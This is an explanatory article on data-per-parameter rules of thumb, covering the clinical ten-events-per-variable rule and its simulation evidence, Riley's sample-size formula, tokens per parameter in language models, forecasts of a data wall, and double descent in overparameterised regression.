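# Data-per-parameter rules of thumb and forecasts of an AI data wall

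## The rules, the models and the forecast in question

A data-per-parameter rule of thumb is a fixed ratio between the amount of data and the number of parameters, the adjustable quantities in a model. The best known comes from medicine, where statisticians long asked for ten patients with the outcome of interest, such as death or stroke, for every parameter they meant to estimate. People now apply similar ratios to large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which have billions of parameters. Forecasts of a "data wall", a point at which a shortage of new human writing stops these models from improving, rely on a similar kind of ratio.

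### A model with three parameters

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 surgical patients, 20 of whom died, and wants to predict the risk for the next patient from age and smoking. The standard tool is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × (decades of age above 60) + b₂ × (1 for a smoker, 0 for a non-smoker)

The numbers a, b₁ and b₂ are the model's parameters. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the 200 recorded outcomes most probable. If those values were a = −2.9, b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.8 (invented figures), the predicted risk would be about 5 per cent for a non-smoker of 60 and about 18 per cent for a smoker of 70.

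Suppose an analyst now adds a useless predictor, whether the operation took place on a Tuesday. Thirty patients had Tuesday operations and six of them died, compared with 14 of the other 170. This difference arose by chance. With the same 10 per cent risk as everyone else, six or more of the thirty would die about 7 times in 100. The fitting procedure cannot distinguish chance from cause, so using this predictor alone it would assign a risk of 20 per cent to Tuesday patients and 8 per cent to the rest, when the true risk for both is 10 per cent.

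This is overfitting, in which the parameters fit chance patterns in one data set. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* describes the usual symptom as predicted risks that are on average too extreme in new patients. The Tuesday example has the same symptom. Chance patterns have more opportunities to arise when there are more candidate predictors, and they are larger when there are fewer deaths.

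### Ten events and ten examples

The ten-events rule limits the number of predictors in a model by requiring at least ten events per variable (EPV). EPV is the number of outcome events divided by the number of coefficients under consideration. The rule's best-known support is a set of simulations from the 1990s. *How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model* gives the example of a model with six coefficients, which needs at least 60 events. The hospital's 20 deaths would allow two coefficients, enough for age and smoking but not for Tuesday as well.

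*Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* points out that the rule covers every coefficient the analyst considered, except the intercept a, and that people sometimes wrongly count only the predictors kept in the final model. An analyst who tries twenty predictors and keeps two needs 200 events. Because the rule counts events rather than patients, the number of patients needed per parameter depends on how common the outcome is. In *From logistic regression to AI*, John D. Cook, who helped to build models for early clinical trials at MD Anderson Cancer Center, works through a different 200-patient trial. The outcome there occurs in 20 per cent of patients, which makes 40 events and allows four parameters, or one for every 50 patients. In the hospital example, where the outcome is half as common, the same rule requires 100 patients per parameter.

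Machine learning has a similar rule. Abu-Mostafa, who teaches the subject at Caltech, tells students that the number of examples N should be at least ten times the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. For example, the family of rules that label everything to the right of some threshold "yes" and everything else "no" has VC dimension 1. It can give a single point either label, but with two points it can't label the left one "yes" and the right one "no". The family that labels points "yes" only inside an interval has VC dimension 2.

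The factor of ten is a practical interpretation of a theorem that bounds the chance of a large gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. The bound behaves roughly like N^d × e^(−N), where N is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension. To keep that expression at a fixed small value, N must grow roughly in proportion to d.

Abu-Mostafa cautions that extra parameters do not always add degrees of freedom, a point people often omit when they repeat the rule. A model that multiplies its input by a × b has two parameters but is no more flexible than one that multiplies its input by a single parameter. The rule therefore applies to a model's effective flexibility, which the parameter count approximates well for simple regressions.

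Practitioners also break the rule with some success. FastML's *How much data is enough?* reports ratios nearer 1:1 in data-science competitions, and describes a text classifier that reached 96 per cent accuracy on two evenly balanced categories with about 15,000 training documents and more than a million input features. The article attributes this to regularisation, which is any method that limits how much a model fits noise. One simple kind multiplies every fitted coefficient by the same factor, which makes the predictions less extreme. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* describes this method for medical models, with a factor that is ideally 0.9 or higher. A model that needs a much lower factor had too little data for its complexity.

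### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose multipliers are its parameters. It processes text as tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word, or roughly four bytes. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early study of how such models improve with size, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

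Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the training score, called the loss, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to each correct token, averaged over all tokens. A token given a probability of one half scores 0.69 and one given a probability of one in a hundred scores 4.61, so lower is better. Some sources report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, meaning the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens each time.

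In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, the software computes the loss, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Most developers add weight decay, a form of regularisation that also pulls each parameter a little towards zero, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it away from zero. To check whether the model has learned general patterns or merely memorised its training text, developers measure the loss on held-out text, which they kept out of training. When a model overfits, its held-out loss rises while its training loss keeps falling.

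An epoch is one full pass over the training text. (The research group Epoch AI, which appears below, is unrelated.) When training repeats text, "how much data" can mean either all the tokens processed or only the unique ones. If developers train a model of 100 billion parameters on one trillion tokens for three epochs, the model processes 30 tokens per parameter, of which 10 are unique. From here on, D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats, N is the number of parameters, and U is the number of unique tokens.

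The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains the factor of six in its appendix. For each token, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ operations.

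The formula leaves out some of the computation, mainly part of the attention step, in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared the formula with a fuller count for three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and found that the fuller count was 1.12 to 1.20 times as high, with the largest gap for the largest model. The formula is close enough for planning. Because it multiplies N by D, a developer on a fixed budget who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens, so the tokens-per-parameter ratio is partly a decision about how to spend money.

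### Total and active parameters

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Many recent models are instead mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. According to the newsletter article *The Parameter Myth*, this design now powers frontier models.

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active on any one token. For example, a model with a trillion total parameters, 50 billion of them active, and 20 trillion training tokens has 20 tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter. The active count is the right one for estimating compute, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) defines N in the formula as the active count. The GPT-3 paper had earlier made a similar adjustment for Google's T5,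 a model in two halves, by counting half of its parameters as active on each token. The right count for overfitting is less clear, since every expert stores something from the text that passed through it. A ratio quoted for such a model is therefore ambiguous unless the count is specified.

### Two ways of carrying the rule over

One way of applying the old ratios to AI implies that language models have far too many parameters for their data. On this reasoning, every parameter uses up observations, tokens are the observations, and a model trained on fewer than ten tokens per parameter must be memorising. Cook says that to someone who has spent a career weighing up one parameter at a time, using so many "just sounds insane."

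The other way leads to nearly the opposite conclusion, that language models do fit the ratio. Cook takes this view, estimating that training typically uses very roughly 100 tokens per parameter, which is not very different from the clinical rule. A figure of about 20 tokens per parameter could also support this view. Epoch AI cites it as the compute-optimal ratio for dense models, meaning the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation.

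The two arguments reach different conclusions about today's models, but both can support a data-wall forecast. If a larger model needs proportionally more text, then a finite stock of text limits how large a useful model can be.

Both arguments also depend on treating a token as equivalent to a clinical event, which it is only loosely. The clinical rule counts the rarer of two outcomes because the common one adds little information. Text has no such rare outcome. Each token is one of tens of thousands of possibilities, and neighbouring tokens, unlike patients, are far from independent. The first argument also assumes that each parameter adds a degree of freedom. Abu-Mostafa warns against this assumption, and weight decay makes it even less likely to hold.

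The weak point of the second is that its two ratios serve different purposes. Ten events per variable is meant to guard against overfitting. Twenty tokens per parameter is the most efficient way to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, and a developer who trains with five uses that budget less efficiently but does not necessarily get an overfitted model. The two numbers are within a factor of two of each other, but this may be a coincidence.

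### Three claims inside the "data wall"

The phrase "data wall" conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is exhaustion, meaning that developers have used, or soon will use, all the public human text worth training on. The second is a pretraining slowdown, in which each new generation of models predicts held-out text only slightly better than the last. The third and strongest is a stall, in which AI systems stop becoming more capable.

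Whether text runs out depends on how much there is and how much developers use. Epoch AI forecasts that developers will have used the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, but also states that this need not halt progress. Predicting a slowdown requires the further assumption that only new text lowers the loss. Developers can also train on the same text repeatedly, train a larger model on it, select text better, or add synthetic data, meaning text that a model or program wrote.

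*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) examines how much data selection and supply have mattered. Patel and Han paired each year's public training recipes with each year's public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Better collections cut the computation needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. They warn that the main source of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data cannot extend the supply. However, they have no active reason to expect this, and they note that data quality may matter less for large models than for the small ones they trained.

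A slowdown would show up in held-out loss, but the leading companies kept those figures private until late 2026, when Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on held-out code from the company's own software. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The earlier period was therefore something like a slowdown.

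The series is limited because it measures code rather than prose and its held-out sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also reports a suspicion that the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts it. A shortage of text would flatten the curve, but so would a company putting its effort elsewhere, so a flat stretch alone does not establish its cause.

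OpenAI did put much of its effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on that stage. Figures from the reply, reproduced in 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), clearly show the consequences. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

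| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed but the score rose by 22 points. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of this gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly the best loss of the four models but scored lower than both o1 and o3. Overall progress can therefore be rapid even when pretraining slows.

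Public discussion seldom keeps the claims apart. In November 2026 Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a panel review published every five years, warned that scaling was running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for frontier models cost too much. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, covered it under a headline about scaling "running out of road". But the panel expects a next phase built on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, so it is forecasting a change of method rather than a stall.

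Still, the slowdown and the stall are not wholly independent. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying a model's knowledge and the later stages as giving it access to that knowledge, so a base model that never improved might eventually limit every model built on it. OpenAI's flat stretch is too short to test this, because it lasted less than three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and capability rose throughout.

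## Simulation studies: where ten events per variable came from and when it fails

Statisticians have tested the clinical rule mostly by simulation. They choose the true coefficients, generate hundreds of artificial patient groups from them, fit a model to each group and measure how far the fitted coefficients are from the true ones.

### Fourteen deaths and seven predictors

In 1985, Frank Harrell and colleagues proposed the equivalent of 10 to 20 events per variable (EPV) on theoretical grounds. The test usually cited for logistic regression is *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable in Logistic Regression Analysis*, by Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues (1996). They used a US Veterans Affairs trial of coronary artery surgery with complete records for 673 patients, of whom 252 died within ten years. With seven predictors, including diabetes, high blood pressure, a history of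 heart failure and the number of diseased arteries, the full data set had an EPV of 36. Peduzzi and colleagues treated the coefficients from that data set as the true values.

They then drew 500 samples at each of six EPV levels (2, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25). Every sample contained 673 patients, and only the number of deaths varied, from 14 at an EPV of 2 to 175 at an EPV of 25. They assigned deaths at random, weighted by each patient's predicted risk, so a patient who survived the real trial could die in a simulated one. The weighting kept the true coefficients fixed as deaths became scarcer.

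The simulations showed no major problems at an EPV of 10 or more. At an EPV of 2, the fitting algorithm failed to converge in 123 of the 500 samples. In the rest, the estimates overstated the effect of diseased arteries by 40 per cent on average and that of heart failure by 30 per cent. For each of the seven predictors, more than a third of the estimates missed the true value by over 100 per cent. Occasionally, a harmful condition appeared significantly protective.

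The results changed gradually with EPV, however, with no sudden shift at ten. At an EPV of 5, the algorithm converged in 497 of the 500 samples. The 90 per cent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, did so 91 per cent of the time for the median predictor. At an EPV of 25, the estimates for two predictors were still off by more than 100 per cent in about a fifth of samples. Ten was a reasonable cutoff. Peduzzi and colleagues had used one data set and no continuous predictors, and they warned that the total number of events or patients might matter as well as the ratio.

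### Why deaths matter more than patients

For a yes/no predictor such as smoking, the variance of the fitted coefficient is roughly 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where a, b, c and d are the numbers of smokers who died, non-smokers who died, smokers who survived and non-smokers who survived. In an invented example, 10 smokers and 10 non-smokers die, and 60 smokers and 120 non-smokers survive. The variance is 1/10 + 1/10 + 1/60 + 1/120 = 0.225, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.47. Ten times as many survivors would lower the standard error only to 0.45, but twice as many deaths would lower it to 0.35. The smallest groups contribute most to the sum, so a study with thousands of patients can still have too few deaths to estimate the coefficient precisely.

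The number of survivors still has some effect on the variance. If the same study had only 20 survivors, a third of them smokers, the variance would be 0.425, nearly double the original figure. But every version with 20 deaths has the same EPV, so EPV doesn't reflect this difference.

### Why the simulations disagreed

Later simulations gave conflicting results. Vittinghoff and McCulloch (2007), in *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable in logistic and Cox regression*, found that an EPV below ten gave acceptable results in a range of circumstances, with severe problems mainly between 2 and 4. Courvoisier and colleagues (2011) found substantial problems above ten and concluded that no single rule based on EPV could guarantee accurate coefficients.

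To find out why, van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion for binary logistic regression analysis*, simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 data sets each. Much of the disagreement came from how researchers handled a problem called separation. In a small sample, every patient with diabetes might die and every patient without it might survive. The coefficient that makes such data most probable is infinite, so the software stops at some arbitrary large number. Discarding these samples removes the strongest apparent effects, which makes the bias look smaller than it is. In one scenario with an EPV of 4 and a true coefficient of 1.39, the average error was 0.57 when van Smeden and colleagues screened for separation directly and 0.19 when they used the cruder cut-off from the 2011 study.

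They also found that the error depended on the strength of the true effect and shrank when they added patients without the outcome while holding EPV constant, as the variance formula suggests. A small bias remained even at an EPV of 150. But Firth's correction, a mild form of regularisation, kept every coefficient finite and brought the bias close to zero throughout. Part of the problem at low EPV therefore comes from the fitting method, which an analyst can change without collecting more data. They called the evidence for a minimum of ten weak.

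### Rare predictors

Ogundimu, Altman and Collins (2016), in *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models*, used a much larger pool of real patients: about two million people from British general practices, of whom some 94,000 developed cardiovascular disease. They set aside the Scottish patients to test the finished models and drew 1,000 samples from the rest at each EPV from 2 to 50. They fitted Cox regression, which predicts the time until an event, with between three and twelve predictors.

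For the models with three or five predictors, all common or continuous, bias in the coefficients was negligible at an EPV of 10. The larger models, which added conditions that few people have, such as type 2 diabetes, atrial fibrillation and renal disease, needed an EPV of 20. At an EPV of 2, only 7 of the 1,000 twelve-predictor models produced an answer.

This happens because a sample that satisfies the rule can include very few patients with renal disease. Twelve predictors at ten events each require 120 events. At the 4.5 per cent event rate in the full records, that means about 2,700 patients, of whom no more than about 13 would have renal disease. The model has to estimate the effect of renal disease from those few people, however many events the other patients supply. The study's discrimination results were less dramatic than its coefficients, with differences in error between the models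 on the order of 0.01. Ogundimu and colleagues still judged ten a poor choice for the Scottish patients and 25 or more a better one.

### What predicts error in new patients

Medical users mostly care whether a predicted risk is right, but the early simulations measured coefficients. In *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*, van Smeden, Moons and colleagues (2019) examined predictions instead. They varied six features of the data, including EPV (3 to 50), the frequency of the outcome (6 to 50 per cent) and the number of candidate predictors (4 to 12). For each of the resulting 4,032 scenarios, they simulated 5,000 data sets. They fitted nine versions of logistic regression to every data set and tested each model on a new sample with about 5,000 expected events.

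Next they measured how much of the variation in prediction error each description of the data could explain. EPV alone explained between 28.5 and 43.2 per cent, depending on the fitting method. Sample size, outcome frequency and number of predictors, entered as three separate variables, together explained between 93.5 and 99.2 per cent. An analyst knows all three when planning a study, so using them instead of EPV requires no extra information.

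Those figures overstate the gap. Prediction error here means the distance between predicted and true probabilities, which is naturally smaller when the outcome is rare and every probability is near zero. On two other measures, how well the model ranks patients and whether its predictions are too extreme, EPV alone explained 18 to 63 per cent of the variation and the three separate quantities explained 19 to 70 per cent. So EPV is a poor guide to the size of the prediction error, but it predicts overfitting, in the sense of the Tuesday example, nearly as well as the three quantities do.

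Fitting methods that shrink the coefficients reduced the error at EPVs of 5 and 10 but made little difference at 50. Dropping predictors that failed a significance test, a common practice in medical papers, generally made predictions worse, even when half the predictors were pure noise. For clustered data, such as patients from several hospitals, Wynants, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2015), in *A simulation study of sample size*, recommended an EPV of at least 10, and up to 50 if the analyst selects predictors by significance test.

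### Riley's criteria

Richard Riley and colleagues proposed a replacement for ten events per variable in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*. A researcher first estimates how well the new model will predict, usually from an earlier model of the same condition, and then calculates how many patients each of several criteria requires. The largest of these numbers is the minimum sample size.

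The estimate is a Cox-Snell R², which measures how much the predictors improve the fit. It is zero for useless predictors, but its maximum depends on how common the outcome is. The maximum is 0.75 when half the patients have the outcome, 0.33 when 5 per cent do and 0.11 when 1 per cent do. Dividing R² by this maximum gives Nagelkerke's R², which runs from 0 to 1.

The criterion that most often decides the answer concerns shrinkage. For a model with P candidate parameters, the expected shrinkage factor is approximately

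S = 1 − P / LR

LR is the likelihood ratio statistic, twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the predictors to a model that has none. A parameter with no real connection to the outcome still raises LR by about 1 on average, because it fits chance patterns. P/LR is therefore roughly the share of the apparent improvement that comes from chance. For S to reach the recommended 0.9, LR must be ten times P, which means ten units of improvement in fit per parameter instead of ten deaths.

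LR also equals −n × ln(1 − R²/S), where n is the number of patients. Dividing R² by S allows for the way overfitting inflates R² in the data used to build the model. Substituting this into the first formula and solving for n gives

n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

With 20 candidate parameters, S = 0.9 and an expected R² of 0.1, R²/S is 0.111 and the logarithm of 0.889 is −0.1178. Multiplying by −0.1 gives 0.01178, and dividing 20 by that gives 1,698 patients. If the expected R² were 0.3, the logarithm would be −0.4055 and the model would need 494 patients. That is less than a third as many, because strong predictors are easier to distinguish from chance.

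The formula does not include the frequency of the outcome, but that frequency determines how many events occur among the 1,698 patients. If 10 per cent have the outcome, there are 170 events, or 8.5 per parameter. At 30 per cent there are 509, or 25.5 per parameter. The maximum R² is higher at 30 per cent, so an R² of 0.1 is a weaker performance there, and weaker models overfit more.

A separate criterion limits optimism in the overall fit, so that Nagelkerke's R² in the development data exceeds its value in new patients by no more than 0.05. This criterion tends to set the required sample size when the model is strong. Another criterion is that the study should estimate the average risk to within 5 percentage points, which takes 385 patients if half have the outcome and 139 if a tenth do.

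Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, added a limit on the average error in individual predicted risks, using a formula from van Smeden's 2019 simulations. For 10 parameters and an outcome in 30 per cent of patients, limiting the average error to 0.05 requires 461 patients, or 13.8 events per parameter. The formula applies to models with up to 30 candidate parameters.

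The original paper's two worked examples show how far the answers can differ. One is a model for diagnosing Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, and the other predicts whether venous thromboembolism, a blood clot in a vein, will return after treatment ends.

| | Chagas disease | Recurrent thromboembolism |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate parameters | 24 | 25 |
| Expected R² | 0.288 | 0.051 |
| Expected R² as a share of its maximum | 48% | 14% |
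| Patients for a shrinkage factor of 0.9 | 623 | 4,286 |
| Patients to meet every criterion | 668 | 4,286 |
| Events | 116 | 577 |
| Events per parameter | 4.8 | 23 |

The models are almost the same size, but one needs nearly five times as many events as the other. Ten events per parameter would give the thromboembolism model an expected shrinkage factor of only 0.79.

These answers are only as good as the forecast of R². The Chagas figure came from a validation study of 138 people, of whom 24 had the disease. If the model really achieved 30 per cent of the maximum instead of 48, the formula would give 1,076 patients and nearly 8 events per parameter. Where no earlier model exists, Riley and colleagues suggest assuming 15 per cent, which turns the method back into a rule of thumb with a sliding ratio. Putting 15 per cent and a shrinkage factor of 0.9 into the formula gives these values:

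| Patients with the outcome | Patients per parameter | Events per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 561 | 6 |
| 5% | 178 | 9 |
| 10% | 120 | 12 |
| 20% | 90 | 18 |
| 30% | 80 | 24 |
| 50% | 75 | 37 |

On this default, ten events per parameter is about right when between 5 and 10 per cent of patients have the outcome, and much too few when the outcome is common. Each row also gives a constant ratio of data to parameters, because the formula makes n proportional to P. In an example from Riley and colleagues, a model for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, needs 5,249 women for 30 candidate parameters and 3,500 for 20, which is 8.75 events per parameter in both cases. A fixed ratio can therefore hold within one prediction problem, but it does not carry over to others.

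### Machine-learning models

van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, compared logistic regression with single decision trees, random forests (which average many trees), neural networks and support vector machines. They started from 1,282 patients with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. They copied each group between 6 and 20 times, generated new outcomes for the copies and trained every method on steadily larger samples.

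They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. They defined "optimism" as the AUC on the training patients minus the AUC on separate patients, and looked for the EPV at which it fell below 0.01. Logistic regression generally needed an EPV of 20 to 50, but 55 to 127 in the cancer group. For random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, optimism often stayed above 0.01 even at EPVs over 200. In one of the few cases where a random forest's optimism fell below 0.01, it took an EPV of 850.

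This is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim people often use it to support, that machine learning needs ten times as much data. The random forests ranked new patients about as well as logistic regression did. Their optimism was high because a random forest can almost memorise its training patients, which inflates the training score without necessarily harming the predictions. The researchers also split the copied patients at random, so copies of the same person landed in both the training and the test groups, which probably made the more flexible methods look better than they were. The ratio also counts predictors rather than parameters. A neural network with ten predictors may have hundreds of parameters, so 200 events per predictor could be fewer than ten per parameter.

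Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025) still described the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble methods as unclear. In *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, they used two large cardiovascular data sets to test whether a guideline for logistic regression also works for random forests and similar methods. *Sample size calculation for training ensemble machine learning models on health data* also starts from the premise that machine-learning models have no established method for calculating sample size.

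Researchers sometimes apply a minimum sample size calculated for regression to other kinds of model. *Comparison of machine learning methods for prediction of venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults* gives a minimum of 26,523 hospital stays for a logistic regression with 82 predictors and an outcome in 0.9 per cent of stays. That is about 239 events, or 3 per predictor. The study relied on the same minimum for random forests, boosted trees and deep neural networks. Its 132,330 development stays were well above the minimum for the regression, but it is unknown whether they were enough for the other models.

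*Development and validation of a machine learning-based risk prediction model for PICC-associated bloodstream infections in preterm infants* reports an EPV of 18.9, from 151 infections and eight predictors. But the model's developers chose those eight from 40 candidates after looking at the outcomes, and counting all 40, as the rule requires, gives 3.8. *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF From 12‐Lead ECG* treats the tenfold figure for machine learning as a rule of thumb and equates more than 11,000 participants with 1,000 events per predictor, apparently counting every participant as an event. *Nomogram analysis of factors associated with prognosis in patients with sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* cites Riley and colleagues as the source of a minimum of 10 to 20 events per candidate predictor, although they wrote to replace such rules.

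### The case for keeping the rule

The old rule is still defensible, at least for small regressions without regularisation. It needs no forecast of R² and no software, and it stops an analyst from fitting seven predictors to 14 deaths. Van der Ploeg and colleagues endorsed ten events per variable as a minimum for logistic regression, though they preferred more, and Riley and colleagues call it "a useful starting point".

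In practice, the rule also usually gives the same result as its replacement. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models for binary outcomes*, a systematic review, calculates Riley minimums for 94 published models, 69 of which fell short. By the old rule, 63 of 95 did. Only 12 studies passed one test and failed the other. Most of these models had so little data that either method, or a simpler one, would have caught the problem. The rule is most useful in that situation and less useful to a researcher with a common outcome, weak predictors or rare conditions, who may meet the threshold and still have an overfitted model.

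Regularisation reduces the need for data but does not remove it, because the amount of shrinkage is estimated from the same patients. Riley and colleagues warn that when a small sample happens to make a model look excellent, the estimated shrinkage tends to be too weak, just when the model needs more of it.

All of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models. The regressions had at most a dozen or so predictors, and the simulations kept many more patients than parameters, even at an EPV of 2. No study in this literature tested a regression with enough parameters to fit every patient exactly. The shrinkage formula doesn't help in that case either, since S turns negative once P exceeds LR. A ratio near ten works for plain regression because the extra error grows roughly with parameters divided by observations, and that relationship need not hold for a model with more parameters than data.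 The studies also trained each model from scratch on their own patients, so they don't cover language models or pretrained models for clinical tables.

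## Mathematical analysis: prediction error when parameters outnumber observations

Mathematicians have worked out how one simple method, least squares regression, behaves when parameters outnumber observations. The method predicts a numerical outcome, such as blood pressure, as a weighted sum of predictors, using the weights that give the smallest squared errors on the training data. If the predictors are independent and normally distributed, an exact formula gives the average error on new cases for almost any number of parameters.

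### An exact formula

Call the number of observations n and the number of parameters p, with one parameter per predictor. The outcome also contains noise, which no predictor explains, and σ² is the variance of that noise. Even a model with the true weights would have an average squared error of σ² on new cases. Fitting the weights to noisy data adds

σ² × p / (n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and

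σ² × n / (p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1.

The average is infinite for the three values of p in between. Leo Breiman and David Freedman published the first line in 1983, and *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) added the second. A model covered by the second line also loses a share 1 − n/p of the signal, the part of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain.

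The table applies the formula to 100 observations and a signal of 5σ². Errors are in units of σ² and exclude the unavoidable error of σ².

| Parameters | Observations per parameter | Error from noise | Share of signal lost | Total added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | infinite | 0 | infinite |
| 110 | 0.9 | 11 | 9% | 11.6 |
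| 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 90% | 4.6 |

The upper rows show why a ratio of ten works in plain regression. With k observations per parameter, the error from noise is about σ²/(k − 1), which is 0.25σ² at five, 0.11σ² at ten and 0.05σ² at twenty. This error depends almost entirely on the ratio, so 100 parameters with 1,000 observations give the same 0.11σ² as 10 parameters with 100. As in Peduzzi's simulations, the error rises smoothly as the ratio falls and becomes severe only near one.

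Whether 0.11σ² is acceptable depends on the strength of the signal. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out when a fitted model predicts better than always guessing the average outcome. The model needs 1.2 observations per parameter if the signal is 5σ², and 11 if it is 0.1σ². With the weaker signal, a researcher who followed the rule of ten would do slightly worse than one who ignored the predictors. Riley's sample sizes vary with the expected R² for much the same reason.

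In the lower rows, error on new data rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit its training data exactly, then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and trained neural networks can show it too. The name also refers to an earlier fall, which is missing here because the small models already include every relevant variable. Noise adds as little error to the model with 1,000 parameters as to the one with 10, but the larger model loses nine tenths of the signal. Its total error of 4.6σ² is barely below the 5σ² that comes from always predicting the average. Hastie and colleagues found that if the signal is no stronger than the noise, no model of this kind past the peak does better than always predicting the average.

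### Why noise peaks and then fades

The reason for the peak is easiest to see with one parameter and one observation. The fitted weight is the outcome divided by the predictor, so if the predictor is 0.01, the fit multiplies the noise by 100. With many parameters, the same thing happens when some combination of predictors barely varies in the sample. When p is close to n, there is nearly always such a combination, and fitting the data exactly requires very large weights on it.

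Once p exceeds n, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly. Suppose there is one observation, with an outcome of 2, and two predictors that both equal 1. The weights (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1) all fit. The formula above assumes that the analyst uses the minimum-norm solution, which is the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, here (1, 1).

Ordinary training often finds this solution without being designed to. Gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the training error, converges to the minimum-norm solution if it starts from zero. In the example, both weights receive the same nudge at every step, so they rise together to 1. *Double Descent* (Christensen, 2024) shows in general form that the starting point matters. Gradient descent from (1, −1) would end at (2, 0), because equal nudges don't change the difference between the two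 weights.

Now suppose that the outcome of 2 is pure noise and that there are ten predictors, all equal to 1. The minimum-norm fit gives each a weight of 0.2. In a new case, where the predictors vary independently with variance 1, the ten small errors mostly cancel, and the average squared error is 0.4, compared with 4 with a single predictor. With 100 predictors it would be 0.04.

The same spreading also damages real signal. If the outcome was 2 because the first predictor has a true weight of 2, the fit still assigns 0.2 to all ten. The squared error in the weights is then 90 per cent of what it would be if every weight were zero, which matches the 1 − n/p in the formula. Christensen calls the lost part unidentifiable because the data contain no information about it. Even a Bayesian analyst would learn nothing about that part beyond what their prior beliefs about the weights already imply.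 Christensen concludes that models with more parameters than observations are not guaranteed in general to predict well, even when the model is correct and the noise is small.

### When a larger model wins

Each row of the table is a separate problem in which the model has every relevant predictor, but real models usually lack some. Belkin and colleagues analysed an outcome that depends on 100 predictors, with 40 observations, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, and gave the model a random subset of the predictors. By their formula, the total error, including noise, is 1.04 with no predictors, climbs to a peak at about 40, and falls to its lowest point, 0.67, with all 100. Extra parameters are worthwhile here because each one adds some of the missing signal.

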